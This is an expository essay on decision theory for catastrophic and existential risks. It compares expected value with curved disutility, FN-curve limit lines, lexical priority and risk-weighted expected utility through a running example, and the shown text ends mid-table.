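# Weighing catastrophic and existential harms by rules other than probability times severity

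## Probability times severity, and four ways to depart from it

In risk analysis, the standard way to compare two hazards is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity and add up the products. Severity means how bad an outcome is if it happens, leaving its probability aside. The sum is the option's *expected value*:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here each p is the probability of an outcome and each v is its value, which is proportional to the amount of good or harm. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) illustrate the rule in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. It favours a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives over the certainty of saving one, because the first option saves 100 lives in expectation.

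*Expected utility* is the same sum, except that a utility function u scores the outcomes, and u need not change in proportion to the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), economists and policy analysts normally apply expected utility to catastrophic risks as they do to mundane ones. Critics, most recently in climate policy, doubt that a rule built for mundane risks can be applied unchanged to the largest harms.

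### Catastrophic and existential harm

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, a United States law, uses "existential risk" only for outcomes that would end in human extinction and "global catastrophic risk" for events serious enough to harm or set back civilization worldwide. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) reproduces these definitions, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) kept the distinction in the assessment that followed from the Act.

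Philosophers usually define the existential category more broadly. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that a definition limited to extinction excludes cases that could be about as bad. A nuclear war might permanently reduce the survivors to subsistence, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. She also counts only *premature* extinction, since humanity must end some day. Here, an existential catastrophe means human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Catastrophic harm is the broader class, and people disagree about how severe a harm must be to qualify.

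### Two options

One pair of options is enough to compare the rules. Option A has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1 million people, and option B has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Under both options, nothing happens otherwise.

- Option A: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths
- Option B: 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

The simple product therefore ranks A as slightly worse. These numbers are hypothetical, and they are close together so that a small change of rule can change the ranking. (Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate for human extinction this century was 6%.) B becomes the worse option if the loss of everyone counts as more than 10 billion deaths instead of 8 billion, which is only 25% more.

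Whether to add that quarter, or a great deal more, is the question behind a famous comparison near the end of a book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, set three outcomes side by side: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Most people, he thought, see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". (Lay people do seem to resist him: Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that they do not judge extinction uniquely bad beside a near-extinction that allows recovery.)

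Parfit argues that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone matters more than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction would also prevent all later human history. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so extinction might prevent nearly all of human history. Counting only deaths gives the opposite ranking. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more, so the first difference is 99 times larger. Parfit expected agreement from two groups with otherwise different views. Classical utilitarians would point to the lost happiness, while people who care more about science, art and moral progress would point to the lost achievements of future centuries.

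This argument is about severity. Someone who accepts it on utilitarian grounds can still multiply probability by severity, counting the whole loss of future welfare instead of the death toll. The size of that loss depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model from Toby Ord in which every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the world is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is high, this value is small even when a billion habitable years remain, because humanity will probably die out long before they end. At a risk of 20% per century, the world is worth four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

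Even the pessimistic figure is enough to make B worse than A, provided that humanity recovers from A and that a century of human life is worth at least as much as the lives of everyone alive today. Four times the toll is far more than the extra quarter B needs to come out worse.

But some people reject the premise that extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves notes that some "person-affecting" theories, on which an outcome matters through its effects on particular people, give this premise less clear support. Views that put relieving suffering well ahead of creating happiness also support it less clearly. Some writers think an early end to humanity would be a net good because of what people do to animals. People who hold these views may see no reason to add the quarter.

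The main reason to keep multiplying probability by severity is that every expected death counts equally, whether it comes alone or among billions. Suppose that A's million victims would be drawn at random from the world's population. Each person then faces a 1 in 100 chance of the disaster and, if it happens, a 1 in 8,000 chance of being among the dead, so their overall risk of dying is 1.25 in a million. Under B that risk is 1 in a million. Anybody who picks A because they especially dread extinction therefore raises the risk to everyone alive by a quarter.

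Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that for a fixed population, the sum of each person's expected welfare equals the expected total welfare. This equality can fail when probabilities are weighted non-linearly.

The argument has force for the 8 billion people in the example. It doesn't apply to people who would never be born, because they have no present risk of death to compare. The utilitarian half of Parfit's case depends mostly on the absence of those people.

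### The axioms behind expected utility

To see what each departure costs, it helps to know what expected utility rests on. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from conditions on a person's preferences between gambles. There are four, and the last two carry most of the later dispute:

1. *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the person finds at least one of them at least as good as the other.
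2. *Transitivity.* If Y is at least as good as X, and Z is at least as good as Y, then Z is at least as good as X.
3. *Continuity.* Suppose Y is at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y. Then there is some probability p such that a gamble yielding X with probability p, and Z otherwise, is exactly as good as Y for certain.
4. *Independence.* Suppose Y is at least as good as X. Then for any third outcome Z and any probability p, a gamble yielding Y with probability p, and Z otherwise, is at least as good as a gamble yielding X with probability p, and Z otherwise.

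Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a real number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Continuity is harder to accept when X is something terrible. Let X be extinction, Y the world as it is, and Z the same world with one extra life saved. Because Z is strictly better than Y, the probability of X that makes a gamble between X and Z exactly as good as Y cannot be zero. So some chance of extinction, however slight, is worth taking to save one life.

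Many people recoil from that, as they do from the thought of risking their own death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to the second case, which is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite a small chance of being killed. Most of us do trade tiny risks of our own death for trifles, but this doesn't settle whether the end of everyone belongs on the same scale. Defenders of absolute priority argue that it does not.

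Independence is the idea that a comparison of two gambles should ignore whatever they have in common. Suppose a person chooses between A and B, but the choice takes effect only if a coin lands heads, and tails brings the same third hazard whichever option they chose. If they prefer B to A without the coin toss, they should still prefer B with it.

The best-known problem for independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who offered people choices like these in the early 1950s. One of 100 tickets will be drawn. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of them also prefer a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 tickets pay $2,400, with the rest paying nothing. The two choices differ only in 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 under both options in the first choice and nothing under both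 options in the second. This combination of preferences violates independence, but many people who understand this see nothing irrational in it.

### Why a curved function is still expected utility

None of the four conditions mentions proportion. The theorem guarantees that some u exists and leaves its shape open.

To measure u by the von Neumann-Morgenstern method, we set it at 0 for no deaths and at −1 for the death of all 8 billion people. We then ask someone what probability of extinction would be exactly as bad as 1 million deaths for certain. Their u for 1 million deaths is the negative of that probability. A person who counts deaths in strict proportion will answer 1 in 8,000, because 1 million is that fraction of 8 billion.

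Suppose another person names 1 in 80,000. For this person extinction is 80,000 times as bad as the loss of a million people, ten times what proportion would give. The expected disutilities are now:

- Option A: 0.01 × 1/80,000 = 0.125 in a million
- Option B: 0.000001 × 1 = 1 in a million

B is eight times as bad as A, so the ranking has reversed, even though this person has violated no axiom of expected utility theory. The ranking changes at an answer of 1 in 10,000. An objection to weighing deaths in proportion to their number is therefore not an objection to expected utility theory.

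Orthodox theory endorses maximizing expected *utility*, but Mogensen explains why this does not imply that it endorses maximizing expected *value*. On the standard reading, the theorem derives u from a person's choices between gambles, so u need not be linear in lives or welfare. A curved u can reflect either a belief that each death is worse when it is part of a larger disaster or simply a dislike of risk, and the axioms do not distinguish between the two.

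Mogensen goes further, arguing that if a gamble may have infinitely many possible outcomes, the natural extensions of the axioms require u to have an upper and a lower limit. Total welfare seems to have no limit, so a rational person's utility could not be linear in total welfare over its whole range.

This does not automatically favour caution about extinction. A curve with a floor must flatten towards the bad end, so each further harm there counts for less. A person with the S-shaped curve that Mogensen uses as an illustration becomes risk-seeking among sufficiently bad outcomes. For everyday stakes, the curve may be so nearly straight that nobody would notice the difference.

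### The four departures

A disutility function converts an amount of harm, such as a number of deaths, into a score of how bad it is. The mildest of the four departures from probability times severity is to curve this function, so that the score is no longer proportional to the amount of harm.

| Departure | What changes | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|
| Curved disutility function | Large harms score more, or less, than in proportion to the deaths | None |
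| Reweighted probabilities | An outcome's weight depends on its place from worst to best as well as on its probability | Independence |
| Lexical priority | Catastrophic harm decides first, and everything else only breaks ties | Continuity |
| Infinite or non-standard values | Extinction is worse than any finite multiple of a lesser harm | Continuity |

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory is the best-known recent version of the second row. She keeps the value of each outcome but changes how much that outcome contributes to the worth of the gamble. She replaces the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, with a strictly weaker condition.

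Lexical priority keeps independence. Stefánsson, a critic of the approach, grants in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that it satisfies every standard axiom except continuity. It violates continuity because the option with the lower chance of catastrophe always ranks higher, whatever the other offers, so no probability strikes the balance that the axiom requires. Infinite values violate continuity because minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity. Both approaches therefore give up the theorem's single real-valued u. Lexical priority replaces it with two scores compared in order, and infinite or non-standard values replace it with one scale that extends beyond the real numbers.

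The rows can also combine. Stefánsson mentions a lexical rule that weakens independence too, by borrowing Buchak's treatment of risk.

The last column covers only axioms, and a departure can have other drawbacks. A curved function satisfies all four conditions but does not count expected deaths equally. The person who answered 1 in 80,000 will choose A over B, even though A gives every person alive a higher chance of death.

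## Counting large harms more than proportionally

To count large accidents more than proportionally, risk analysts usually raise the number of deaths to a power. An accident that kills N people scores Nᵃ, and the analyst chooses the exponent a. If a is 1, the score is the number of deaths. If a is 2, an accident that kills 100 people scores 10,000, which makes it as bad as 10,000 accidents that kill one person each.

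Any exponent above 1 produces catastrophe aversion, a preference for many small accidents over one large accident with the same expected number of deaths. An exponent below 1 produces the opposite preference, which Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call catastrophe acceptance.

Option A in the running example has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1 million people, and option B has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all 8 billion. Dividing B's expected score by A's gives:

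(0.000001 × 8,000,000,000ᵃ) ÷ (0.01 × 1,000,000ᵃ) = 8,000ᵃ ÷ 10,000

B is worse when this ratio is above 1, which happens once a exceeds about 1.025.

| Exponent a | B's expected score divided by A's |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 1.025 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 72 |
| 2 | 6,400 |

An exponent of 1.025 would hardly affect decisions about ordinary accidents, since 100 deaths at once would count as 112. It matters here because B kills 8,000 times as many people as A, and over a range that wide, the choice between two modest exponents can affect the decision more than anything an analyst knows about the probabilities.

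The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends extra weight for large disasters with an example that Rheinberger and Treich quote. Three hazards each have 200 expected deaths. One has a 1 in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Sunstein would deal first with the threat to 200 million, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. Squaring the death tolls also ranks that threat first, with expected scores of 40 billion, 80,000 and 40,000. But his argument only supports scoring the largest threat above the certain loss of 200 people, and doesn't establish how far above. The factor of a million between their scores here comes from the choice of exponent.

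An analyst using the power function must also decide what counts as one event. Suppose an epidemic kills 10,000 people in each of 100 countries. With an exponent of 2, it scores 1 trillion as a single event but 10 billion, a hundredth as much, as 100 national events. Rheinberger and Treich describe a catastrophe as a bunching of deaths, and they leave open whether the deaths must share a cause, a place or a time.

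### Limit lines on FN curves

Safety regulators have written catastrophe aversion into their rules for hazards such as chemical plants. They use a frequency-number curve, or FN curve, which shows how many times a year, on average, a hazard will kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the quantity by ten. Regulators draw a straight line on the same graph and check whether the curve stays below it.

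TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general formula for a limit line:

yearly frequency of N or more deaths ≤ C ÷ Nᵅ

C is the highest frequency the regulator allows for accidents that kill at least one person, and α determines how steeply the line falls. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls a slope of −1 risk neutral and a slope of −2 risk averse.

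The Dutch criterion for major industrial hazards had a slope of −2 and set C at 1 in 1,000 a year. The British criterion comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* fixed a single point, at which an accident that kills 50 or more people becomes intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for inspectors of major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, assumed a line with a slope of −1 through that point. Extending both lines to the whole world population gives these limits:

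| Deaths, at least | British limit per year (slope −1) | Dutch limit per year (slope −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

The Dutch limit in the last row allows one extinction in a period more than four trillion times the age of the universe. Nobody could show that an activity meets it, because the chance of a mistake in the safety analysis would be far larger than the limit. Regulators used the line to judge single facilities, where the worst accident might kill a few thousand people, and never meant it for extinction risks. The slope is only part of the problem, since even the British line, extended in the same way, allows one extinction in about 58 times the age of the universe.

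Neither country treated its line as an absolute limit. Dutch authorities could approve a plant above the line if they gave reasons, and they also had to justify the risk from a plant below it. On 1 January 2024, new national rules replaced the FN curve with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds (Post, 2023, *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*). But when a development might exceed the old guideline value, Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid* (2024) still asks planners to calculate the chance of ten or more deaths and compare it with that value.

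The withdrawn British guidance stated that recent research had questioned the use of a mathematical formula for scale aversion, so inspectors were to judge sites by the expected number of deaths. Another guide, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, quotes advice that gives catastrophe aversion a less formal role. British firms may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the advice was to consider the possibility of many people dying at once when making this judgment.

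A committee that advises on Dutch flood defences proposed a different formula, which TU Delft also describes. It adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths per year and compares the total with a limit. If we treat the chances in the running example as yearly, A scores about 310,000 and B about 24 million, so B is 78 times as bad. But the formula gives the wrong ranking at high probabilities. The certain death of 100 people scores 100, because the standard deviation is zero, while an even chance of the same 100 deaths scores 50 + 3 × 50 = 200, so the formula ranks the certain deaths as less bad. Nobody is likely to apply it to such a choice, but the power function never produces this error.

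### Why limit lines can be inconsistent

For a hazard with only one possible size of accident, a limit line and a power function give the same ranking. If we again treat the chances as yearly, A exceeds the extended Dutch line by a factor of 10 trillion and B by a factor of 64,000 trillion. B's excess is 6,400 times as large as A's, the same ratio we get when we square the death tolls.

The two methods can give different results when a hazard can cause accidents of several sizes. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that a limit line can then lead to inconsistent judgments, because the result depends only on the point on the curve where the frequency is highest relative to the limit.

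Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, reproduce the counterexample. The limit is 1/N per year. Plant P has an accident that kills 10 people once every 10 years, and plant Q has one that kills 100 people once every 100 years. Each plant only just meets the limit. If an inspector assesses them as one system and adds their limits together, the system should also only just pass. Instead it passes easily:

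- 10 or more deaths: frequency 0.11 a year, limit 0.2
- 100 or more deaths: frequency 0.01 a year, limit 0.02

The system reaches 55% of its limit at the first point and 50% at the second.

Companies could exploit this by submitting two unacceptable plants as one. If both accidents were 20% more frequent, each plant would fail on its own, but together they would reach only 66% of the joint limit. If the inspector closes this loophole by applying the original limit of 1/N to the pair, P and Q, which passed separately, fail together. The owner then has a reason to submit them as separate plants.

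Expected disutility avoids the problem because expected scores can be added together. P and Q each cause one expected death a year. Together they cause two, and if the limit for each is one, the combined limit is two. The same holds for any exponent.

Evans and Verlander's other objection is that a limit line can lead to unreasonable decisions because most of the curve doesn't affect the result. A plant R whose curve follows the limit of 1/N exactly, up to accidents that kill 1,000 people, would cause about 7.5 deaths a year on average, while Q causes one. Both are equally tolerable under the limit line.

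Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility instead. Their argument counts against the lines but not against catastrophe aversion, since a regulator can still choose an exponent of 2. A cost-benefit analyst can similarly give large harms extra weight by raising the monetary value of each death. The standard method multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life, the amount people would collectively pay to prevent one expected death. When Rheinberger and Treich wrote, the US Environmental Protection Agency used about $8 million. They report that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used $28 million when he estimated the cost of human extinction in 2100, because he wanted the figure to reflect the horror of the event. With 12 billion victims, the cost came to $336 quadrillion. If each death in option B counts 3.5 times as much as each death in option A,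 B is 2.8 times as bad. An advantage of Posner's method is that anyone can see the size of the premium and dispute it.

### The conflict with equal risks

Catastrophe aversion can conflict with spreading risk fairly. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) considers people who judge outcomes by the number of deaths and who, other things being equal, prefer to spread risk evenly. He proves that they must be risk-prone about deaths rather than catastrophe-averse.

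Counting large harms more than proportionally can favor unequal risks. Suppose a danger to two people will cause one expected death. Either one person is certain to die and the other is safe, or each has an independent 50% chance of dying. With equal risks, there is a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance of one death and a 25% chance of two. Equal risks seem fairer, but they could kill both people, while the other arrangement kills exactly one. Under the power function, the certain death scores 1 and equal risks score 0.5 + 0.25 × 2ᵃ, which is below 1 only if a is below 1. With an exponent of 2, equal risks score 1.5, so a regulator following this rule should choose the certain death of one person.

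Rheinberger and Treich point out that Keeney's theorem assumes each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, each has a 50% chance of dying, but only one will. A catastrophe-averse person can therefore be fair when a lottery is possible, though people who live near a chemical plant rarely have one. The conflict between fairness and catastrophe aversion also doesn't arise in choosing between A and B if A's victims are a random sample of humanity, because everyone then bears the same risk under either option.

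Another kind of fairness concerns how people fare relative to each other afterwards. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has an unknown defect. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of dying however they split up. If they take separate planes, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four die, but almost no chance that anyone is bereaved. Schelling thought they should fly together. But the president and vice-president of the United States fly separately, because the country needs one of them to survive. Rheinberger and Treich use both cases to show that whether people prefer to risk dying together depends on the context.

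Human extinction would leave no one bereaved, like a crash that kills a whole family travelling on one plane. People who fear large disasters mainly because of the grief and hardship of survivors therefore have less reason, on that ground, to fear extinction than a war that spares a few people. It would be strange for a theory of catastrophe aversion to imply that extinction is better than near-extinction. Avoiding that result requires a different reason for the aversion, such as that something valuable depends on somebody surviving, which is similar to the reason for keeping the president and vice-president apart.

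### Whether a death is worse among many others

The basic objection to an exponent above 1 is that each victim loses the same thing whether they die alone or with a million others. A regulator who squares death tolls gives an accident that kills one person a score of 1 and an accident that kills 1,000 people a score of 1 million. The regulator would therefore allow 999,999 separate accidents that each kill one person in order to prevent the larger one, which is nearly 1,000 deaths for each life saved.

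One reply is that the score is meant to cover more than the deaths. A disaster that kills much of a population can also destroy the hospitals, farms and governments that survivors need. Sunstein's example is persuasive because it is hard to imagine the United States functioning after losing 200 million people. But on this view, each death still counts equally. The extra harm is later deaths, poverty and disorder, which an analyst could estimate directly. There is no particular reason for these harms to grow as the square of the initial death toll, and at the scale of a train crash they may grow no faster than the toll.

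Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, reject every function of the number of deaths as a model of an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents signal future trouble. People may learn of a serious danger from a small accident with an unfamiliar technology, but learn nothing new from a much larger one whose cause is well understood. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths but did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry.

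A further, technical difficulty is that a measure of social welfare can respond to catastrophe only if it is non-separable, as Rheinberger and Treich explain. This means that people unaffected by a decision may still influence how we should judge it, which many scholars regard as a defect. Suppose a regulator squares the total number of deaths in a year from all causes. Because about 60 million people die each year anyway, an accident that kills 1,000 people adds almost exactly 1,000 times as much to the score as a single death does, so the rule gives ordinary accidents almost no extra weight. It still gives extra weight to extinction, but B becomes only about 54 times as bad as A, instead of 6,400 times. The strength of the rule therefore depends on deaths that have nothing to do with either option.

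The other main reply is Parfit's argument that extinction is worse than its death toll alone would make it, because it would also prevent humanity's future. Mogensen describes a further reason, which is that humanity is itself valuable and that we have reason to conserve it, however many people the future would contain.

If these replies succeed, they support a separate penalty for extinction, and a power function is a poor substitute for one.

 

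The future is lost only when nobody is left to recover, so the score should jump at extinction, but Nᵃ rises smoothly. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone, and he thought the step from the second to the third was larger than the step from the first to the second. With an exponent of 2, the 99% war scores 98% as much as extinction, so the first step is 49 times as large as the last. The exponent must be about 69 to make the last step larger, and two deaths at once would then be hundreds of billions of billions of times as bad as one. Someone who agrees with Parfit would do better to count deaths proportionally and add a fixed amount for extinction.

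How large the fixed amount should be depends partly on whether the value of a world is the sum of the values of the lives in it. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe a world of 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 1, where we can either raise everyone's welfare to 2 or create any number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. Creating enough new people is better if we add up welfare, but raising everyone to 2 is always better if we care about average welfare, because the new people can never bring the average up to 1.5. Someone who cares about the average might therefore choose a small fixed amount for the loss of future generations.

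Tarsney and Thomas show that this contrast weakens when a large population exists whatever we do. Adding a few lives to a huge population changes its average welfare by an amount nearly proportional to the sum of the differences between each new life's welfare and the old average. Someone who cares about the average will make almost the same choices as someone who adds up those differences. Past people and animals belong to this background population, and Tarsney and Thomas argue that it is large enough to make extinction matter considerably more on the average view. The argument strengthens the case for a large penalty only if future lives would be better than the background average.

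### What people prefer in experiments

Regulators have sometimes defended catastrophe aversion by saying that the public wants it. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones, even when the small accidents did much more harm in total. TU Delft likewise justifies a slope of −2 by citing public aversion to large death tolls. However, most of the experiments suggest that the public does not have this aversion.

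Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. According to Rheinberger and Treich, more than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.

Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents worse. When the participants had to choose how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents. People placed a higher value on safety on the Underground than on the roads, but Jones-Lee and Loomes attributed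 all of this difference to control, voluntariness and responsibility, and none of it to the possibility of a large accident.

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results of this kind. They classify 13 as showing catastrophe acceptance, three as showing aversion and three as mixed. Some studies estimate an exponent, which was 0.84 in Rheinberger's own experiment on road accidents. That value would make option A about five times as bad as option B.

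That estimate should not carry much weight for extinction. Most of the studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the choices are hypothetical. Researchers usually ask participants to ignore the wider social costs that worry Sunstein. The results also vary with the hazard. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion when they asked about nuclear accidents that would kill 4,000 to 20,000 people. Hubert and colleagues found it among 22 senior French officials, though they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of their own position.

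The wording of the question can reverse people's answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the description mentioned lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. When it mentioned deaths, 78% chose the gamble, although the outcomes were the same. James Druckman later described both the deaths and the lives saved, and 43% chose the certain result. It is difficult to infer a stable exponent from answers that depend this much on wording.

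Fairness complicates the evidence further. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, tested Keeney's conflict. They asked people whether it is better to lose one unidentified person out of 100 for certain or to expose each of the 100 to an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. The independent risks carry a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 participants, 100 approved of the certain loss, which suggests catastrophe aversion. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the test, 42 out of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

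Keller and Sarin also described 100 islanders who need a scarce serum. Giving everyone the same dose leaves each with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all of it to the 50 northerners leaves them with a 5% chance and the southerners with a 15% chance. Both plans have 10 expected deaths, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this choice as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses spread the possible death tolls more widely. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 deaths to 3.00, a difference no participant could have noticed. The participants' choices almost perfectly matched their views of which plan was fairer, so the experiment is good evidence that people care about equal risks but very weak evidence about their attitudes to catastrophes.

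Another explanation is psychophysical numbing. Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues found that people responded less to a given number of lives saved as the number at risk grew. If participants chose to prevent single deaths because they could not imagine a loss of 300, their answers reflect that limit more than a considered view about value. Rheinberger found a different motive when he questioned his participants afterwards. They held the authorities responsible for repeated small accidents but tended to see a rare large one as bad luck.

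The best-known evidence on extinction comes from Schubert, Caviola and Faber, who surveyed 2,507 British and American participants across three samples. They described a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone, and asked whether the difference between the two was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the smaller one. Most participants said it was not, which agrees with a simple count of deaths, though they thought extinction should be prevented.

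More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the question concerned an animal species, when the cause of human extinction involved less direct harm, or when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences. They also tended to find it uniquely bad if it meant losing a utopian future. The researchers concluded that people usually concentrate on immediate deaths and suffering. On that reading, many participants had not considered the argument from lost futures, so they were not rejecting it.

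These findings bear most directly on regulators who justify a steep limit line by appealing to public opinion. In most of these studies, the public did not want such a line for accidents that kill up to a few hundred people, and an elected government has some reason to respect that. The experiments are much weaker evidence against the argument that extinction deserves extra weight because civilization would collapse or the future would be lost. That argument depends on consequences that participants were told to ignore, so their answers can neither confirm nor refute it.

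## Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Someone can count every death equally and still give the worst case more weight than its probability alone would. Rank-dependent weighting allows this by making an outcome's weight depend on both its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes. The economist John Quiggin developed the idea in 1982. Philosophers mostly discuss a later version, risk-weighted expected utility, which Buchak (2017) summarises in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*.

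### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's example is a choice between two jobs. A dull but stable job has a utility of 4 for certain. A job at a start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Multiplying each utility by its probability gives the start-up 4.01, so it is slightly better. We get the same total if we start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvements:

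- 1 for certain: 1
- a further 3 with probability 0.8: 2.4
- a further 2 with probability 0.3: 0.6
- a further 1 with probability 0.01: 0.01

Buchak then applies a *risk function*, r, to each of these probabilities. If r(p) = p², the 80% chance counts as 0.64, the 30% chance as 0.09 and the 1% chance as 0.0001. The start-up is now worth only 3.10, and the stable job is better. In general:

risk-weighted expected utility = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

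The utilities run from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, and each P is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases, and it goes from 0 when p is 0 to 1 when p is 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as p² is, the person is *risk-avoidant*, which means they discount an improvement more heavily the less likely it is. The weight of an outcome therefore depends on both its own probability and the probability of a strictly better outcome, as Easwaran (2026) puts it in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*.

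Much of the theory's appeal is that it permits the choices Allais described. Let utility equal money and let r(p) = pᵏ with k = 1.2. The gamble with one losing ticket is then worth about $2,398, less than the certain $2,400. But 33 tickets that pay $2,500 are worth $661, more than 34 tickets that pay $2,400, which are worth $658. These are the preferences that violate independence. Many people have them, but that may be "neither here nor there" when the question is what is rational, as Ahmed remarks in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*. A defender of expected utility can also redescribe the outcomes, so that losing after turning down a sure thing includes regret. This helps less with extinction, because nobody would be left to feel regret.

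### Why A and B keep their order

Suppose utility is linear in deaths and r(p) = p². Option A's worst outcome is 1 million deaths, with a 0.99 chance of avoiding it. Option B's worst outcome is 8 billion deaths, with a 0.999999 chance of avoiding it.

- Option A: −1,000,000 + 0.99² × 1,000,000 = −19,900
- Option B: −8,000,000,000 + 0.999999² × 8,000,000,000 ≈ −16,000

Both scores are about twice the expected number of deaths, so A is still slightly worse. A worst outcome with probability q gets a weight of 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², which is almost exactly 2q when q is small. The rule gives extra weight to the worst outcome under each option, however bad that outcome is. A million deaths is the worst outcome under A and extinction is the worst under B, so both get a weight of about double their probability.

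A more cautious person has a higher k and multiplies small risks by about k instead of 2, which makes little difference to the ranking. Buchak has suggested that it is reasonable to care about the bottom half of outcomes five times as much as the top half, but not much more. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, translates this into r(0.5) = 1/6, which corresponds to a k of about 2.6. B becomes worse than A only when k is above 47, and someone that cautious would rather save one person for certain than have an even chance of saving all 8 billion.

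A risk function with a different shape can reverse the order much more easily. Let r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᶜ, with c below 1, so that a worst outcome with probability q gets a weight of qᶜ. B is worse than A if c is below about 0.976. At that value, a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 0.49, so a person with this function would seem almost indifferent to risk in everyday choices. If c is 0.5, B is 80 times as bad as A. The weight given to extinction depends on how r behaves within a millionth of certainty, and a person's choices about jobs or insurance provide almost no evidence about that.

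### Expected shortfall and maximin

Bank regulators use a simpler measure called *expected shortfall*, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, or whatever share the regulator chooses. Extinction happens in one ten-thousandth of B's worst 1% of cases and nothing happens in the rest, so B's expected shortfall is 800,000 deaths.

| Cases counted | Option A, average deaths | Option B, average deaths |
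|---|---|---|
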